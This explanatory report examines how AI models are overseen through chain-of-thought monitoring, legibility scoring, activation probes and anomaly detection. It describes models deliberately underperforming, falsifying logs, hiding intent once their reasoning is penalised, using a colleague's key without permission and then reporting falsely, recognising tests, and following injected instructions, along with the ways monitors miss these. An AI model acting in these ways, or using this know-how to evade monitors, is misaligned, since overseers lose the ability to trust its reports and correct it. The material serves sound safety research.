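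Even with triage, nobody reads the inputs that the program passes. In the earlier example, it would pass 980,000 of the million inputs, including 20 of the 100 bad ones. A random check of 1,000 of those 980,000 would have only about a 2% chance of including a bad input. Sending planted cases through the program as well as to the reviewers would reveal the program's misses much faster.

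## Can people judge a model by reading its written reasoning?

Reviewers who investigate a suspicious case can often read the model's reasoning as well as its input and actions. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It produces each word based on the text so far, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training program makes whatever it wrote in the successful attempts more likely.

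The reasoning can reveal why a model did something. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes tests in which a second model had to work out what the first had done. The second model did substantially better with the chain of thought than with the actions alone. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite a real case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught them, but the system was not running at the time.

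### Legible or faithful

Reviewers need reasoning that is legible, meaning they can follow it, and faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning can have one of these properties without the other.

In one test, OpenAI checked whether a monitor could tell when a controlled change to a health question had influenced the model's answer. The change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought, though readable, was unfaithful and contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than its predecessor's did, so a reviewer might have learned more here from the answer than from the reasoning.

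DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, occasionally switches to Chinese while reasoning about a question in another language, and a reader who knows no Chinese can't follow those parts of its reasoning. DeepSeek added a training reward for keeping to one language and found that it slightly lowered the model's performance, so some of the switching was probably useful.

Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. Davies and Bearman describe three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, each needing a different test.

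| What goes wrong | How to test for it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then constructs a justification | Plant a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the hint |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or delete steps | Accuracy doesn't fall as it should |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning | Accuracy falls although the meaning is the same |

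### Evidence of drift from ordinary language

Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found very unusual wording in the chains of thought of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, when they compared its word frequencies with those of ordinary web text. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, reproduces some of their results. On science questions, o3 used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do. One passage contains the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

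Anyone would notice that passage, but some of o3's other habits are easier to miss. While planning to deliberately do badly on a task, it wrote that it wanted to "appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning people who might check its work. A follow-up that Schoen co-wrote, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), tracked such words through part of o3's training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common, and they increasingly referred to something outside the task, such as whatever was grading or monitoring the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these words. A reviewer with a single transcript could easily take "scoreboard" literally and miss that the sentence was about being graded.

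In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jozdien (2025) looked for similar problems in models from several companies. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility. Much of it was gibberish. But Jozdien had used R1 through an outside hosting company, and the gibberish disappeared when another researcher repeated the experiment through a different host.

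| DeepSeek-R1 on the same questions | Original run | Repeat with another host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

The improvement was largest where the original reasoning had been worst. On questions whose original chains averaged 7 or more, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. Jozdien accepted that a faulty setup had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but added that illegible reasoning could still help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would help more. In another of the paper's experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness correlated very little overall.

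The evidence for drift is much stronger for o3 than for reasoning models in general. The researchers who studied o3 had access to OpenAI's own model, and they saw changes during training, which a faulty host can't explain.

### Shorthand, leftovers or breakdown?

The odd words might be a useful private shorthand. People's own notes often make sense only to the writer, and a model that earns rewards only for correct answers has no reason to write for anyone else. As 1a3orn points out, cutting out such words should then hurt performance a great deal. Their frequencies should also follow the pattern found in human languages, where the *r*th most common word appears roughly in proportion to

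1 / (*r* + *b*)^*a*

with constants *a* and *b* that depend on the language.

These words could instead be leftovers from training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a whole attempt, so if a model happens to repeat a word after good reasoning and then gets the right answer, training strengthens both the reasoning and the repetition. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. Removing leftovers should hurt performance little or not at all. Jozdien favours a version in which the words carry no reasoning but give the model extra steps to compute, and so expects removing them to make performance slightly worse.

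The third possibility is that the output has broken down, as it seems to have done with R1's first host. If running the same model with a different setup improves both legibility and accuracy, the gibberish was probably a fault. A breakdown might also be useful by accident. In one passage, o3 repeated a few words over and over, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the problem. 1a3orn suggests that this kind of filler may help a model get unstuck. If so, the filler should come in long stretches, and removing it should make the model perform somewhat worse.

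Removal experiments are hard to interpret. A model that normally writes "marinade" may do worse without it just because the edited text is unfamiliar. For a fairer comparison, researchers could remove the same amount of ordinary text from other chains. They could also replace the odd words with plain ones, which should preserve accuracy if the odd words are shorthand that can be translated.

Different oddities may also have different causes. Schoen has since said that o3's heavy repetition came almost entirely from its later safety training, while capabilities training alone shifted the meanings of words. Deliberate hiding seems a less likely cause of words like "marinade", because o3 used that word slightly more on science questions than in alignment tests, where it had more reason to expect a suspicious reader.

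### Scoring legibility from 0 to 4

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025) has a language model score each chain of thought for legibility. A score of 0 means the text is gibberish or in a different language from the question, 2 means only parts make sense, and 4 means everything is easy to follow. A separate score from 0 to 4 measures coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning is present. A chain in the wrong language can therefore score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

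Google DeepMind's researchers scored the legibility of a model's reasoning only when it led to a correct answer on a hard problem. They left out easy problems because a model may not need the reasoning it writes for them, and wrong answers because confused reasoning may then just reflect a lack of ability. Five models averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum score, and no chain of reasoning scored below 2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%. These results are compatible even with Jozdien's original ones, because the worst chains in those mostly led to wrong answers.

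Some chains can still be poor when averages are this high. A model would get the lowest of the five averages, 97.3%, if one chain in 19 scored 2 and the rest scored 4. A reviewer would learn more from the number of low-scoring chains than from the average.

Davies and Bearman proposed a similar scale from 0 to 4 in November 2026, and added that developers should calibrate the language model's scores against human ratings. An earlier version of their proposal measured the share of the reasoning that a program classified as human language. That measure would miss much of what is odd about o3's reasoning, since "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" are all English words.

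### Can a model's score stand in for a human reader?

Google DeepMind's researchers tested their scorer by damaging good chains of thought. They encoded some in other characters, rewrote some in an invented language and replaced words with nonsense. Legibility scores fell to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. They also wrote a set of test cases from a chemistry problem and adjusted the scorer's instructions until its scores matched their own. These checks show that the scorer detects obvious damage, but they are weaker evidence that it would detect a subtle drift in legibility. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know all the ways real reasoning might become illegible.

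A language model judging legibility could be too generous, because models can follow some text that people can't, such as the unreadable prompts and compressed messages that researchers have written for them. It could also be too strict. Readers told Jozdien that GPT-4o had given poor scores to some reasoning that was hard to follow but legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studies legibility between models of different ability, which matters because models now monitor one another and learn from one another's reasoning. A weaker model may be a better substitute for a human reader than a strong one, but only a comparison with people could show that.

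Human ratings are also limited, because someone could rate "the scoreboard may check this" 4 and misunderstand it completely. To measure understanding, researchers would have to ask readers questions with checkable answers, such as what the model will do next or whether it has detected that it is being graded. A language model's score would be a reasonable substitute for human readers if it predicted how well people answered such questions, but not if it predicted only how easy they found the text.

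### What the leading developers disclose

Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three disclose something about legibility, faithfulness and monitoring, but their disclosures are hard to compare.

| Developer | Legibility | Faithfulness | Does reasoning help a monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own measures | Scores for "unfaithful thinking" in an automated audit | Compares monitors with and without the reasoning on a sabotage test |
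| OpenAI | Its own evidence, plus an assessment by UK AISI | Tests whether a monitor can detect that a planted change influenced the answer | Compares reasoning only, actions only and both |
| Google DeepMind | Scores in line with the 0 to 4 scale | Separate research, but no regular results in its safety reports | Compares reasoning only, actions only and both |

Davies and Bearman count only the last column as full disclosure. Outsiders can't check most of these results without the raw chains of thought, so Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outside evaluators access to them. METR, for example, has received raw chains from developers for a pilot assessment.

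OpenAI's main measure is monitorability, which depends on how well another model can answer questions about what the first model did. Its score combines two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. This measure is closer to what a reviewer needs than a legibility score, but it depends on the monitor as well as the reasoning.

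By this measure, Astra's reasoning was less useful than its predecessor's, mostly because Astra wrote less. Its chains were more often empty or nearly empty, and they tended to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. In three of OpenAI's test environments, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared chains of similar length, but it remained in two others, including the health questions with the planted change. On coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, a description that is easy to read and accept.

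UK AISI found that people could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but that it was more compressed than its predecessors' and contained more unclear phrases, some of which would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. Astra could also do much more without writing anything down. When it had to answer competition maths problems immediately, it solved about half of those that would take a person 31 minutes, while its predecessor managed this only for problems that would take 3.6 minutes, although UK AISI says Astra may have encountered some of the problems in training. A legibility score would not show this improvement, because it covers only what the model writes.

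Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model makes a similar distinction. It calls the model's reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but says that monitoring it is "more challenging compared to past models".

Reviewers can't use a model's reasoning, however legible, if they don't receive it. OpenAI provides summaries in place of raw reasoning, and in UK AISI's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

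### The risk of training for normal-looking reasoning

Developers could reward models for writing clearly. DeepSeek did this by rewarding its model for keeping to one language, with only a slight loss in performance. But the reward measured only the share of words in the right language, so a model could get the full reward while using English words whose meanings had shifted. The text would look tidier, and a reviewer would have fewer clues that the words no longer had their usual meanings.

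Penalising the content of the reasoning is riskier. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour, but made it hide its intent. Similarly, if a developer trained away every mention of "watchers", the model might still adapt its behaviour to being monitored but no longer write about it.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model only on its final outputs can make its reasoning look misleadingly safe, even if the reasoning itself isn't graded. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because each word depends on those before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe output more likely, so training rewards the reasoning along with the output. The paper introduces a mitigation for each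 problem.

o3's later training shows how hard it is to interpret an improvement. In one test, the model had to decide whether to falsify a log. Between a late stage of its capabilities training and its release, the share of attempts in which it falsified the log fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share in which it reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

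A developer that trains on a legibility score has the same difficulty, since a higher score could mean the reasoning is clearer or better disguised. Keeping some tests out of training would help, as would comparing faithfulness scores from before and after post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text). Davies and Bearman want developers to report this comparison for each major model release. OpenAI is using the reasoning it can still read to check other methods of detecting this behaviour, in case models stop writing it down.

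## Would inspecting a model's activations close the gap?

A model computes activations for every input, even when it writes down none of its reasoning, so a reviewer who could read them would not have to rely on the model's own account. However, model metamers show that activations can hide something that is obvious from the input. Suppose that a picture of noise, *x*′, and a photograph, *x*, produce the same activations at stage *k* of a network:

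*a*ₖ(*x*′) = *a*ₖ(*x*), so *a*ⱼ(*x*′) = *a*ⱼ(*x*) for every later stage *j*

A program that reads only stage *k* or later must therefore give the same result for both pictures, even though a person would tell them apart at once.

Real metamers match only approximately. Feather and colleagues obtained correlations close to 1, but a detector trained on the remaining differences might identify the metamers. The stages before the matched one generally respond differently to the noise than to the original input, so a detector that reads the whole network has more information to use. In networks with connections that skip stages, a difference could also bypass the matched stage, so Feather and colleagues matched only stages where all the branches rejoin.

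A second network could help too, because late-stage metamers made for one standard network usually fail on others. An attacker could match several networks at once, but *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* shows that, at least with convolutional networks, this can produce natural-looking pictures, which might no longer seem odd to people.

Metamers are also a worst case, because researchers design them to match the activations of a natural input. A fooling image only has to produce a label, so its activations can differ from those of an ordinary image. Kervadec's team studied nonsense prompts and found that a simple classifier could distinguish their activations from those of ordinary prompts. Activations may therefore often contain signs of an odd input, but someone has to work out how to interpret them.

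### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation creates a picture that excites one unit of a network as strongly as possible:

*x** = argmax *a*ᵤ(*x*)

The method uses the same gradient ascent that Nguyen's team used to make fooling images, but it increases the activation of a unit *u* inside the network instead of the score for a label. It usually adds rules that favour natural-looking pictures. The resulting image may still look nothing like the photographs that normally activate the unit.

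In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these pictures help people predict what a unit will do. In the main experiment, ten people saw reference pictures for a unit and then chose which of two photographs would excite it more. The references were either synthetic pictures or real photographs that excited the unit strongly or weakly. People did better with photographs as references, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, people who knew this kind of network did no better than those who didn't.

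Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. To choose reliably, they had to know which part of the photograph the unit responded to.

| Reference pictures | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
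|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66% to 67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

The advantage of photographs disappeared in the harder task, where people guessed little better with either kind of reference than with none. The first task was also close to a best case, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's response.

Someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this by adding a small circuit to an image classifier. One unit in the circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture generated for a visualisation, which is easy because the synthetic pictures start as noise. The circuit then passes on the signal of a unit that responds to feathers if the input is a photograph, or of one that responds to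 doughnuts if it is synthetic. The circuit's output therefore responds to feathers in normal use, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Manipulating every unit in the last layer this way reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use this trick to mislead an outside auditor.

The visualisations were also questionable in a network nobody had manipulated. If a visualisation of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. But in the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a visualisation and for photographs of its category were about as different as the activations for photographs of unrelated things. They became more similar only in the last third.

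Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's response to a picture *x*. A perfect visualisation would provide the pictures with the highest and lowest responses, along with those two values, *f*ₘₐₓ and *f*ₘᵢₙ. Anyone who then guesses the midpoint for every other picture will never be wrong by more than

(*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ) / 2

The theorem shows that no other way of using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error if all we know about *f* is that it comes from a neural network. Whatever prediction method we use, its largest error will be at least that big on some possible unit with the same visualisation. For example, two units could both respond most to the same swirl and least to a black square, while one responds strongly to a photograph of a bus and the other hardly at all.

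This is consistent with the 82% in the first experiment, because visualisations can help with many units and still mislead a reviewer about the one that matters. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network, but not to confirm a conclusion about it.

### Features that someone has to name

Single units are hard to interpret partly because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes an activation as a sum of patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time:

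*a* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how strongly it is present (usually zero), and *b* is a constant. Training finds the patterns but doesn't name them, so researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it most and deciding what they have in common.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), people inspected 30 random features from each layer studied. They judged 80% of the features in GPT-2 Small, a small language model, to be interpretable, and the share ranged from 60% to 97% between layers. Kissane and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that human judgement may be flawed. If 24 of 30 features look interpretable, the true share in that layer could be from about 63% to 90%. A feature can also seem to make sense for the wrong reason,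 much as people found "volcano" a plausible label for an orange curve until they saw other labels that fitted.

Asking raters to predict what activates a feature is a stricter test than asking them whether the feature makes sense. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 features from image models. Raters receive an explanation of a feature and choose which of two similar pictures activates it more. Across eight combinations of image model and dataset, raters given written descriptions chose correctly 59% to 74% of the time. Raters shown pictures that strongly activated the feature did better in every case, choosing correctly 61% to 75% of the time. Adding pictures that barely activated it raised the range to 68% to 77%.

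High-activation examples alone can be ambiguous because several properties often occur together. A set of birds with pale tails might share a colour or a pose, or might all be flying. Gu and colleagues therefore strengthened or weakened a feature inside the model and turned the altered activations back into a picture. Changing one feature made the tail whiter and left the rest of the bird unchanged. Adding such pictures improved the predictions in seven of the eight cases, by up to 1.8 points.

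The rater in this benchmark was GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model, so the scores show which explanations help a model. People might need different ones.

### Translating activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of the same language model:

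1. The first copy stays unchanged. It reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one token and one layer as a list of numbers, *h*.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce *h* again. Its attempt is *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both the verbaliser and the reconstructor to make the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² smaller.

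The idea is that a description must contain a good deal of what was in the activations if another model can rebuild them from it. The researchers measure success as

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

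A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved, which is another case of models using text that people can't follow. The researchers largely prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They also checked the finished systems for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

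Editing a description of a model's activations can change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The edit worked only about half the time. When it did, the model ended the poem with "mouse" or "house". This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because it connects the description to the model's behaviour.

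The method has also helped investigators find the causes of unexpected behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive behind a deliberately misaligned model's dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time with other tools, so most investigations still failed. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive, while those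 from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

The descriptions often contain invented details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model had read. Another named a specific Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Further training did not make false claims less common.

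A reviewer can check the verbaliser's claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check its claims about what the model was planning this way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activations don't contain. Metamers would also remain a problem. The verbaliser receives only the activations, so if noise matched a photograph's activations at that layer, it would presumably describe the noise as a photograph.

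### Tests that a model recognises

Anthropic used the same method to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not state. The descriptions showed signs of it on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

A person could easily take one of these problems for a normal request to fix some code, while the model's activations contain signs that it is a test. This is the reverse of what happens with fooling inputs, which look odd to people but which the model treats as ordinary. In a more elaborate test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer or write that it suspected a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed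 to manipulate me."

Evaluation awareness can make tests understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 26% of the test cases, the measured misbehaviour rate will be 7.4%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate will be only 1%, although its behaviour in real use is the same. Making a test look realistic to human reviewers is not enough to prevent this, because the model may still recognise it.

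To get the 26% figure, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description for any of them referred to an evaluation. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of doing so, 26% of transcripts would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

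The comparison with real use is more informative because the researchers applied the same procedure to both. For coding, the closest comparison was with 50 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions. Two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so the difference for coding may be smaller than in the headline figures.

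Two further checks support the measure. Rewriting test questions to sound more natural lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations where the researchers tried it. For example, they rewrote one chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Adding a pattern of activations associated with being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

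But a low rate doesn't show that a model is unaware. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them. Random sampling usually missed the short passage where it did so, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test. Describing every token would take a lot of computation, since each description is about 500 tokens long. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens.

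Asking the model whether it was being tested would take less work than inspecting its activations, but the question might prompt it to connect clues it had not connected earlier, and its answer might not be honest. Mythos 5's answers about the developer it attacked had already shown how much a model's answers can differ from its actions.

### Detecting unauthorised actions

A readout, also called a probe, is a much cheaper way to look for one particular thing. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

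score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is high for examples of the target behaviour and low for others. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

In *The Agent Knew* (October 2026), Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram trained readouts on agents that sometimes exceeded their authority. One agent had to install a software update, but the only key it could find belonged to a colleague and had a note saying it was not for automation. The agent used the key anyway, then asked for permission as though it had not yet acted. When the colleague refused, it reported that the update could not go ahead.

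Each task had two versions that differed in one fact, such as whether the user had approval, so the readout could not succeed just by recognising a risky type of action. The readout flagged 84% to 98% of unauthorised actions across four open models, and 7% to 14% of the same kinds of action when they were authorised. A language model that read the agent's reasoning did about as well once the agent had written its plan. But when the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, a second readout, trained to predict false reports, did better than the monitor that read the agents' text. The readouts also used about a hundred-millionth as much computation as the agent's own step.

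The results were very different when someone else's text misled the agent. The researchers tested their original readout on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The hidden instructions were signed with the user's name.

| Agent and conditions | Injected actions flagged by the original readout | Injected actions flagged by a readout trained for this case |
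|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 7% | 89% |
| gpt-oss, told to ignore instructions in tool data | 12% | Not reported |
| Gemma-4 | Not reported | 88% |
| Gemma-4, told to ignore instructions in tool data | 9% | Not reported |

The researchers had set the threshold to flag 10% of harmless actions, so the original readout flagged injected actions about as often as harmless ones. Fayyazi and colleagues explain that the readout detects whether the agent treats an action as unauthorised. The agents took the injected instructions for the user's own, and gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the injected actions. This seriously limits the readout's use for catching forgeries, because such a readout is least likely to react when the forgery has fully succeeded.

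The researchers trained the new readouts on injected actions from 29 tasks. The readouts also worked on kinds of injected goals left out of training, so they had not just memorized the training attacks. When the system used them to interrupt suspicious actions on 68 new tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. However, all the attacks used the same style of injection, and the researchers did not test agents trained to evade the readouts.

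Fayyazi and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this kind can do better than chance until the agent has read the fact that distinguishes the authorised version of a task from the unauthorised one. Before then, both versions give the agent the same input and so produce the same activations. Similarly, if a forged invoice contains exactly what a genuine one would, they can be told apart only by checking something outside the document, for example by calling the supplier.

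Readouts can still help people decide what to review. In one test, the system responded to the first alarm by altering the agent's activations and having it redo the step, and to later alarms by sending the proposed action for approval. This cut the share of Gemma-4's unauthorised tasks that ended in a violation from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed the authorised ones. A simulated approver that knew the rules handled the requests in this test. When another model handled them instead and could pass unclear ones to a person, it passed on about a quarter of the requests.

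### Checking for the usual reason

All these readouts need examples of the behaviour they are supposed to catch. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without such examples, by checking whether a model produced an output for its usual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will still be there. If a thief plans to swap the diamond for a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. People watching the cameras would notice nothing, but the difference might be detectable in the model's computation.

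In the general version, *f*(*x*) measures some property of the model's output, and E[*f*] is its average over a trusted set of inputs. For a new input *x**, the method asks how much of

*f*(*x**) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the trusted set. An ordinary anomaly detector, like a perplexity filter, looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual processing, so it could flag an ordinary-looking input that the model handles strangely, or pass a strange-looking one that the model handles normally. Noise that matched a photograph from an early stage onwards might well pass.

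A forgery could also pass inspection if the model processes it exactly as it would a genuine document. The vault example works because the model predicts the theft, but an agent that does not suspect its board papers are false may comply for the same reason it usually obeys the board.

The method also depends on solving several hard problems: defining precisely what counts as an explanation, finding explanations in large networks and testing whether one applies to a new input. The Alignment Research Center says there is a good chance that finding the explanations won't be possible. It describes its current work as theoretical research, and its executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

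Other researchers have tested simpler versions that compare activations statistically, without fully explaining the model's behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag cases that differed substantially from the training cases, using many kinds of internal measurement and scoring rule. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.
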